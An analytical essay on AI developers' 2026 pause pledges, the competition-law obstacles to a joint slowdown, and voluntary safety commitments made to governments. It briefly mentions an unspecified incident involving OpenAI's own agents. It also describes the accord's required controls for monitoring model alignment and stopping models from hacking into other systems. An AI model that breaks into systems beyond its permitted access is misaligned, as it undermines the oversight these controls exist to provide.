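Pachocki did not propose a number for the first limit or a date for adopting it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he also did not say how to measure whether monitoring had improved enough, or who would verify it. But OpenAI gave its rivals a clearer picture of its progress by publishing the scores, and asked for nothing in return.

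### What each pledge would cost to break

| Pledge | Conditional on rivals? | Who checks | Penalty for a breach | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June: support for a verifiable joint slowdown | Yes | Not settled | None | None so far |
| Anthropic, September: embedded evaluators | No | Six METR employees | Public criticism | Staff time and some loss of secrecy |
| OpenAI, September: embedded evaluators | No, though it followed Anthropic's promise | Evaluators chosen by OpenAI | Public criticism | Unknown |
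| OpenAI, September: pause in training and evaluating its most capable models | No | OpenAI | Public criticism | A "real competitive cost", without a figure |
| Anthropic, November: pre-training delay | No | Anthropic; METR's team could probably tell | Public criticism | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November: 14-day wait | No | Anthropic; METR's team could probably tell | Public criticism | Up to two weeks' use of each new model in research |
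| OpenAI, November: common capability limits | Yes | Not settled | Not settled | Release of sensitive data |

Companies have acted on the unconditional pledges, but the two that depend on rivals are still proposals. In a prisoner's dilemma, one would expect the reverse. The most likely explanation is that a company can carry out a small unconditional pledge immediately, while a conditional one requires negotiations, a way to measure compliance, and someone to judge it.

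If Anthropic began its training run early, it would owe its rivals nothing. Shareholders might sue if the company had misled them about the delay, but a lawsuit would compensate them without reinstating the delay.

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused work at different times, and neither made its pause conditional on the other's. Even so, separate pauses can slow the frontier. Suppose two evenly matched companies each stop for six weeks, one after the other. After twelve weeks, each has made six weeks of progress, the same as if they had stopped together. But halfway through, the company that stopped first is six weeks behind and must rely on the other to take its turn. Developers could turn this into a conditional commitment by agreeing to alternate short pauses, similar to Schelling's small instalments. Each would then risk falling only a week or two behind.

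### Self-interest

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. It announced the training delay eleven days later. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post written months earlier, had observed that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, because the revenue would continue while its competitors stopped advancing.

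This objection applies more to a freeze on training than to a shared limit on capability. Suppose one developer is at level 10 on some scale of capability and its rival is at level 7. If both stop all training, the leader keeps its three-level lead for as long as the pause lasts. If they instead agree not to go beyond level 11, the rival can catch up while the leader waits at the limit. The leader would therefore lose more of its lead under a shared limit of the kind OpenAI proposes than under a freeze, and it would be hard to accuse a leader that accepted such a limit of protecting its position.

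The delay Anthropic announced gives its rivals six weeks to catch up and does not restrict them, so it makes little sense as a way to hold them back. It may still have helped the company's reputation with regulators and recruits. Amodei is open about the benefit to recruiting. In his November essay, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, so that those companies would copy it. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when the most careful company is also the leading one.

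Anthropic's decision to invite METR also counts against the charge that its call was only for show. METR's report embarrassed Anthropic two weeks before its listing, and Anthropic could not dictate the conclusions. But the company controlled much of the published evidence, and investors might well have welcomed the news that its models were improving twice as fast.

### Too little, or not theirs to decide

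Mowshowitz objects that the standard Anthropic sets for others is still "woefully inadequate". In his view, the company is racing towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and it draws its competitors into both races. If its own precautions cannot make superintelligence safe, companies that copy them will not be safe either. Amodei answers that the danger depends mostly on how carefully developers build and govern their systems, and that they can make it very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. The disagreement matters a great deal for pacing, because a six-week delay is useful if careful work is enough, and several more would be more useful, but a short delay mostly postpones the problem if nobody yet knows how to control a system much smarter than people.

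Another objection is that private companies should not be choosing how fast AI advances, even if they choose caution. Altman partly agrees. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Amodei also wants society to have a say, and asks for a law that would take some decisions away from his own company.

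In the meantime, the companies decide when to pause and resume, and waiting for a law would also be a choice. The Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves, and the White House Accord they signed in September relies on voluntary steps. An interim rule could still limit their discretion. For example, Anthropic could let METR decide whether Anthropic has met the higher standards it set for starting the January training run.

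## Competition law and the design of a joint pause

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided on their own to stop some of their work in 2026. If they had agreed with each other to stop, they might have broken American competition law, which treats an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as one of the most harmful kinds. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause needs firm commitments, notice to the other developers, verification and consequences for defection, and that each of these would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

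### A pause that starts with a failed test

Felstead's main example is *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI. It describes a pause that begins when a model fails a safety test and divides the process into five steps.

1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people, finding flaws in software or helping to make biological weapons.
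2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and any similar models. The developer also holds back their release, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, investigates why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls.
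5. Work resumes once it meets set safety thresholds.

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a pause would begin when a model failed a test and end when the safety thresholds were met. Developers would have to stop only when there was evidence that a particular model was dangerous. An open letter in 2023 instead asked every laboratory to stop training for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that a laboratory should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

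Alaga and Schuett suggest a stricter standard for resuming work than for continuing it. Suppose a model fails if it helps untrained people complete more than 30 percent of the steps in a dangerous experiment. Developers might resume only when that figure drops below 10 percent. If the limit were 30 percent in both cases, a small fix could lower the figure from 31 percent to 29 and let everyone resume work, and the next version might fail again.

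The scheme does not define how badly a model must do to fail, or how similar two models must be for the failure of one to stop the other. If similarity is defined broadly, one mistaken result could halt the whole industry. Suppose five developers each test four models a year, and each test has an independent 2 percent chance of failing a harmless model. The chance of at least one needless pause in a year is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent.

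Developers could also misuse the scheme. A leading company might falsely report a failure to delay its rivals, and a company that was behind might welcome any pause that let it catch up. Alaga and Schuett hope that transparent tests and whistleblowers would expose such misuse. They also warn that developers who kept improving their methods on small models during a pause could make a sudden leap when it ended.

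### Four versions of the scheme

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the pause. The last column of the table gives Felstead's view of the legal risk in the United States.

| Version | Who makes a promise | Who enforces it | Who decides when to resume | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, to each other | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | High |
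| Mutual auditor | Each developer, to the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Lower than for a pausing agreement, but still serious |
| Required pausing | Nobody, because the law imposes the duty | A regulator | The regulator | Very low |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, because a single developer that refused to take part might cause severe harm. A pausing agreement would be binding, and an independent arbitrator would settle disputes. But if a company broke the agreement, a court might only make it pay the agreed penalty, and the company could decide that continuing was worth the price. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest tying the penalty to revenue.

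They find the mutual auditor especially promising because it would be useful and fairly realistic. In 2023, only ARC Evals, which later became METR, seemed able to do the job. METR now has six people inside Anthropic. If OpenAI gave METR similar access, one organisation would have inside access to both companies, but neither would yet have promised to pause when the other's model failed.

In the long run, Alaga and Schuett want a law that requires developers to test their models and pause. They think an elected government should be involved if a model seriously threatens the public. But passing a law takes time, developers may lobby to weaken it, and a regulator may be reluctant to enforce it.

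### A pledge by the researchers

Employees could also organise a pause without their companies. Under a proposal from May 2026, researchers would pledge to stop advancing AI for a set number of months once enough of their colleagues at all the leading laboratories had made the same pledge. The proposed laboratories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research.

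Organisers would first survey researchers about the conditions they would accept. A website would then publish the number of signers at each laboratory without naming the laboratories. The proposal was partly inspired by biologists who gave up their own work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

This is a threshold pledge, so signers risk little until enough people have joined. After that, each one risks losing their job. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China could attract the government's attention. A signer who stayed at work would face no penalty. The pledge will also weaken as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will be able to stop the work by leaving.

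Alaga and Schuett's pause starts when a model fails a test and ends when the problem is under control. The researchers' pause would start when enough people had signed and could end after the agreed number of months, even if nobody had made the models safer. It would mainly gain time and put pressure on governments.

American competition law gives employees more freedom to act together than it gives companies. The Clayton Act of 1914 protects normal union activities, including strikes over pay and conditions. A walkout over what a company builds might fall outside that protection. A pledge to walk out would be especially hard to defend if executives signed it too, because it would start to look like an agreement between their companies. Several executives signed the July open letter.

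### What the Sherman Act bans

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". In 1897, the Supreme Court took the word "every" literally and condemned a rate agreement between western railroads without regard to whether the rates were reasonable. Because almost any contract restrains somebody, the Court has since 1911 read the law to ban only unreasonable restraints.

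#### What counts as an agreement

A plaintiff must first show that the companies agreed. A company that slows down on its own does not violate section 1, even if its rivals independently do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint based mainly on the fact that telephone companies had stayed out of each other's territories. Each company could have had its own reasons for doing so.

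Companies can make an agreement without signing anything or even talking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. His letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same request. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough to prove a conspiracy.

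An invitation to collude can be illegal even if nobody accepts it. In 2004, the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, told investors on a public call that the company would raise its prices if its only major rival cooperated. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, treated this under a separate law as such an invitation, and Valassis settled in 2006.

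Conditional commitments by AI developers can take the same form. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and outsiders could verify that they had. The comparison with Valassis is imperfect because Anthropic's stated purpose was safety and it wanted policymakers to join the discussion. But if a company made its condition more precise to reassure its rivals, it would also make its invitation clearer.

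#### Two ways to judge an agreement

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without considering whether they did any good. Price-fixing is the best-known example. Felstead explains that agreements between competitors to limit what they produce or develop are usually illegal per se too.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

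### How the law applies to each version

Voluntary pausing carries little antitrust risk because the developers make no agreement with one another. Alaga and Schuett advise developers to make their commitments without first discussing them with each other, and to report a dangerous discovery without mentioning any plan to pause. This would reduce their legal risk, but it would also leave them guessing about each other's plans, so even firms that prefer joint restraint might end up racing.

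A pausing agreement carries the most risk because the developers would be promising each other to withhold products, and a court could hold that illegal per se. Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers could avoid the problem if each signed a separate agreement with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Pausing would then be a condition of membership. Alaga and Schuett stress that they are not antitrust experts, and their idea seems too optimistic because courts often treat the rules of an association of competitors as an agreement between its members.

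Felstead considers the mutual auditor more defensible because each developer signs only with the auditor. But one firm's failure would still stop another firm's work, a point also made in the 2025 paper on laboratory collaboration. Toys "R" Us lost a case over a similar arrangement. It made separate deals with toy manufacturers to keep popular toys out of discount warehouse clubs, and several manufacturers agreed only if their competitors did too. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had in effect agreed with each other. An independent auditor would have no sales of its own to protect, which might make a court more sympathetic, but the developers' promises would depend on each other in the same way.

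The auditor could reduce the legal risk by changing the third step. When one developer's model failed, the auditor would test the other developers' models for the same capability and stop only the developers whose models also failed. Each developer would then pause because of what its own model could do. But rivals could keep training until the auditor had tested their models, and those that passed could overtake the developer that had stopped.

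Required pausing largely avoids the problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors.

### Safety as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, developers could not defend a pause merely by arguing that it would make the world safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had barred its members from discussing prices with clients until the clients had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition benefits the public, so a court could not accept that competition among engineers was too dangerous.

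AI developers would be making much the same argument as the engineers if they told a judge that competition was forcing them to neglect safety. Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not the companies' customers. But harm to non-customers does not distinguish AI from engineering, since a bridge collapse can also kill people who never hired an engineer. The developers would therefore have to persuade the court that the size of the danger justifies an exception that Congress did not write.

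Developers would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. Customers cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, so a common test could help them choose between products. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court recognised that private safety standards can benefit consumers if experts set them through a process that protects against bias. A company that holds back its model until the model meets such a standard can still compete to meet the standard first. The argument is much weaker if a company's model has passed the test but the company has to stop because a rival's model failed.

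The developers could also argue that a court should not condemn their agreement per se. The Supreme Court generally reserves that treatment for kinds of agreement that judges know well, and a joint safety pause would be new to them. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the college sports case that Felstead quotes on output limits, the Court struck down limits on televised football. But it judged them under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, because college teams have to cooperate to hold games at all.

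Judges have good reason to be wary of agreements to slow research. In 1969, the U.S. government accused the major American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. If the accusation was right, their agreement delayed a technology that would have protected the public. A pause in AI development could also delay safety improvements, unless its terms let developers keep working on them.

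### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all such subscribers in the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

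The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his proposals and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they also cite the July open letter as evidence that coordination had begun earlier. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

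The July letter is weak evidence, because competitors may petition the government together. The Supreme Court protected that right in 1961, in a case about railroads that campaigned for laws against the trucking industry. The September posts are more useful to the plaintiffs, but Musk and Altman endorsed Amodei's call only in general terms, and Altman's one firm promise, to admit evaluators, doesn't limit what OpenAI develops. The plaintiffs could compare the posts to the cinema case, since Amodei publicly invited his rivals to act together and they responded favourably.

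The companies' later conduct might strengthen or weaken the case. Both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some work in the following months, but OpenAI stopped after an incident with its own agents, and Anthropic did not make its delay depend on anyone else. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before also makes it harder to show that subscribers have lost anything, because the plaintiffs would have to prove that progress would otherwise have been even faster.

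The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge denied its bid to separate itself, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). This procedural decision did not determine whether the four companies had made an agreement.

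#### What losing could cost

Successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases receive three times their losses, and each company in a conspiracy can be liable for the full amount. Suppose that 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a court finds that a six-month pause made their subscriptions worth 5 percent less. They would have lost $60 million, so the companies would owe them $180 million. If business customers had spent $60 billion over those six months and suffered the same percentage loss, they could claim $9 billion.

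Felstead thinks the threat of litigation may discourage companies even from safety cooperation that would turn out to be legal. Companies could face years in court, further class actions, and lawsuits by states, which do not have to follow federal enforcement decisions.

#### A lawsuit for a pause

Companies could also be sued for refusing to stop. In November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California state court to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the nonprofits base their case on the state's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health.

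If the court ordered a pause, the companies would not need an agreement with each other. But if they settled the case by jointly promising to pause, subscribers could argue that the settlement was itself an agreement between competitors.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his September essay. He wanted the U.S. government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied, "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". The companies have also asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

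FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the AI developers' sincerity because they are asking for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He told an audience in Washington that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". Regulation can keep out new companies that cannot afford to comply, and an exemption could let established ones stop competing with each other. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

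Other officials doubt that the companies need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, promising to meet with any frontier laboratory that has a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law already allows "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, also thinks existing laws are sufficient to deal with dangerous products.

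These remarks mostly concern cooperation on safety and do not establish that a joint pause would be legal. Companies can probably share information about cyberattacks, compare testing methods and give evaluators access without special permission, provided they do not share their business plans. Agreeing on how quickly to develop new models is much riskier legally. Altman is probably right about the work he wants to start now, but Amodei has good reason to want legal protection for the next step. A waiver covering only conversations would not cover a resulting agreement to slow down.

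The terms companies are willing to accept for a joint pause would be better evidence of their motives than their request for legal protection, which they would need whether they wanted to prevent a disaster or protect their profits. A company concerned only with safety should be willing to accept a government observer at every meeting, an expiry date, and a ban on discussing prices or customers.

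### Ways to make a joint pause lawful

#### Guidance from the agencies

The Justice Department and the FTC could explain which kinds of cooperation they consider acceptable. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Felstead wants any new guidelines to specify when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason.

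The agencies issued similar guidance in 2014, explaining that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Congress added a statutory exemption for such sharing the next year. But Mondaq cautions that the 2014 guidance covers technical threats and does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer would be useful, but neither it nor general guidance would prevent subscribers or state governments from suing. The September lawsuit could have gone ahead even if both agencies had approved of everything the companies did.

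#### Protection for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to companies that set up a joint research venture. Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason, and if the companies notify the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that this protection is only partial. Developers could use the Act for a joint laboratory that studied how to control AI systems, but it generally does not protect terms that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a pause would.

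#### An exemption or a duty

Congress could allow developers to agree on a pause, or it could require one. If it only allowed an agreement, a company could refuse to join and overtake those that joined. A legal duty would bind every developer in the country. Felstead considers a duty the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near future. He also opposes giving AI companies general immunity, and wants any exemption to be too narrow to serve as cover for ordinary collusion.

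#### A government-sponsored agreement

The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to help with national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement can use it as a defence against antitrust claims, including those by private plaintiffs. The attorney general must first find that the government could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition. Federal officials attend the meetings, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

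The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more goods to the people who needed them, whereas a pause would hold products back. The president would have to argue that slower AI development helps defend the country, and a court might disagree. Still, an agreement of this kind would protect developers from private lawsuits without a new act of Congress.

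### The law in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. It also covers looser forms of coordination. Alaga and Schuett warn that even talking about plans to pause could violate it. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide annual revenue.

Unlike the Sherman Act, the EU treaty has a written exception that lets competitors agree to restrict competition. Their agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary, and not eliminate competition. In 1999, the European Commission used this exception to allow most of Europe's washing-machine manufacturers to agree to stop making their least energy-efficient models. The Commission estimated that the benefits to society were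 more than seven times the extra cost of buying better machines.

AI developers could use that decision to argue that a joint pause also benefits society. But the washing-machine makers had good estimates of how much electricity their customers would save, whereas nobody can measure how much a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They also gave up only their worst products, while AI developers would delay their most advanced ones.

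In 2021, the European Commission ruled against Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen for agreeing to limit technical progress. They had promised each other not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, and Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. A pause that stopped AI developers from improving their safety methods could look much like that agreement. If the pause affected customers in Europe, it would have to satisfy European law even if the developers had an American exemption.

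## Joint promises made to governments

Rivals can also make the same promise to a government instead of to one another, as AI developers did in 2023, 2024 and 2026. A company that signs such a promise has no obligation to its rivals, which makes the arrangement look less like a cartel. But none of the three texts sets a penalty for breaking the promise, so compliance depends heavily on whether the government wants the companies to keep it.

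| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| Main duty | Test models, protect them and report on them | Stop if the company cannot keep a model's risks below a threshold | Set up internal controls and have an outsider audit them |
| What ends the duty | Regulation of the same issues | No end stated | No end date, though the signers think laws may follow |
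| Who checks | Nobody in particular | The company, which must report publicly | An auditor that the company hires |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

### Eight promises to the Biden White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House (2024) announced the following July that Apple had signed too.

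The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model. Other promises were to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publicly describe each model's abilities and limits, study harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

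At first, these promises covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others already released, so a company behind the leaders could release a new model that the promises didn't cover. In September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. This condition depended on lawmakers, so the companies could not end the commitments by agreeing among themselves. But they could neglect them with few consequences while they waited.

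### Scoring the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

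| Group | Companies | Average score (percent) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signers | 16 | 53.3 | 19.5 |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4 | 6.9 |
| Other companies | 10 | 40.7 | 11.4 |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0 | 15.6 |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6 | 6.4 |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with 4. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

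Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure is possible. There were three questions, so the other five companies could each score at most two thirds, and the average could not exceed 20.8 percent.

A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence from the companies themselves, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92.2 percent, partly because companies that made no such models got full credit. The average among the eight companies that did make them was 83.9 percent.

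The companies seem to have kept their promises most reliably when doing so also helped their business. All 16 published what their models could do, which also helps promote their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. A pause would require a far greater sacrifice than any of these steps, so the scores give little reason to expect companies to keep a promise to pause.

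The study has no scores from before 2023 and does not compare the signers with companies that never signed, so it cannot show whether the promises changed the signers' behaviour. An earlier check by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, which Wang and colleagues summarise, has the same limitation. She asked the first seven signers what they had done in the first year, and six replied. She found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report problems.

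### The Seoul threshold

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would manage severe risks from their most advanced models. The companies included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and G42 from Abu Dhabi. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

The text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) comes closer to a joint pause than the other two. Each company must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, check how close its models are to them, and plan how to keep the risks below them. If it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The duty therefore lasts until the company finds a way to reduce the risks enough.

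Each company sets its own thresholds. It should get advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but it does not need anyone's approval. Suppose two companies build models that each add a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe a year. If the first has set its threshold at 1 in 10,000 and the second at 1 in 100, the first has to stop, but the second can go ahead without breaking its promise.

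Governments could have closed this gap by setting the thresholds themselves. At the end of the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government. But according to *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025), governments spent the next year competing to benefit from AI, and G7 leaders barely discussed the safety of advanced models when they met in June 2025.

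#### Does one company's breach free the others?

The Seoul text has no escape clause for a rival's breach. If one company released a model above its own threshold, the other 19 would still be bound by their promises to the governments, though they would have two ways to relax those promises.

A company could judge its model's danger relative to the danger that rivals' models already pose, as OpenAI's advisory group does. The Seoul text leaves room for this, since it allows thresholds to take account of "deployment contexts" and other relevant factors.

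The company could also rewrite its policy. The signers said their approaches to all eight numbered paragraphs might change, as long as they explained the changes publicly. That includes the fourth paragraph, which contains the promise not to develop a dangerous model. When Anthropic removed its general promise to pause in February 2026, it published its reasons, so it could argue that it had complied with the Seoul text. A critic could reply that a right to change an approach does not extend to abandoning its purpose, and no court or arbitrator is assigned to settle the disagreement.

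### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a page or two long. The signers were President Trump, Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the promises of 2023 and 2024.

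IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. Each company is to set up four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
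3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

None of these four promises limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build it, so a company with excellent controls could keep them all while racing its competitors. The Seoul signers at least accepted that they might have to stop.

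The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is currently no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Two auditors could therefore approve a company's controls after very different tests, and a rival would not know how much to trust either approval.

The accord is not legally enforceable, and it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally" binding and said the industry would police itself. When a reporter asked why the rules were not tougher, he said the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

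Consumer law might penalize companies that break these promises. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and has done so over broken privacy promises. But the promise would have to be specific enough for the FTC to show that the company broke it. A company could hardly deny failing to hire an auditor, but it could argue for years about whether its controls were "robust".

#### The dates set in December

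On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set some dates. The first two columns of the table are based on the White House statement reported by CNA.

| Due | Step | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | That the company has announced one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety | The auditor's name, if either side discloses it |
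| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Have the board committee review compliance | That a meeting took place, if the company reports it |

The dates make a vague promise specific enough that a missed deadline would be visible. However, the companies say only that they "will aim to" hold the board meeting by the end of January. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have 31 days to examine the company before then, so some committees may have little outside evidence to review. Anthropic has a head start because METR's staff began work there in October and the accord accepts an evaluator in place of an auditor.

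By February, somebody could score all six companies on these five steps, as Wang and colleagues did for the 2023 promises. A perfect score would show that the companies had created the right offices and documents. Outsiders would need the auditors' findings to learn whether the controls work, but the five steps don't include publishing those findings.

### What a government can add

A government can set a common date on which both developers must start, so that neither has to wait for the other to go first. This helps little in a prisoner's dilemma, because each company would still gain by ignoring the date. The December dates have not tested this, since a company that hires its auditor early does not fall behind its rivals.

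A government can also hold information that companies will not show each other. The Seoul signers promised to share details too sensitive to publish, giving them only to trusted bodies, including their home governments. Officials could then tell each company whether the others were complying without revealing how the others' models worked. In the second payoff table, a developer has to be two-thirds sure that its rival will show restraint before doing so itself, so an official report that raised its confidence from 50 to 80 percent would make restraint its best choice.

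Companies would have to trust the officials not to pass secrets to a favoured competitor. The Seoul signers are also based in many countries, so no single government could collect information from all of them. For example, it would be hard for an American official to vouch for Zhipu or for a Chinese official to vouch for OpenAI.

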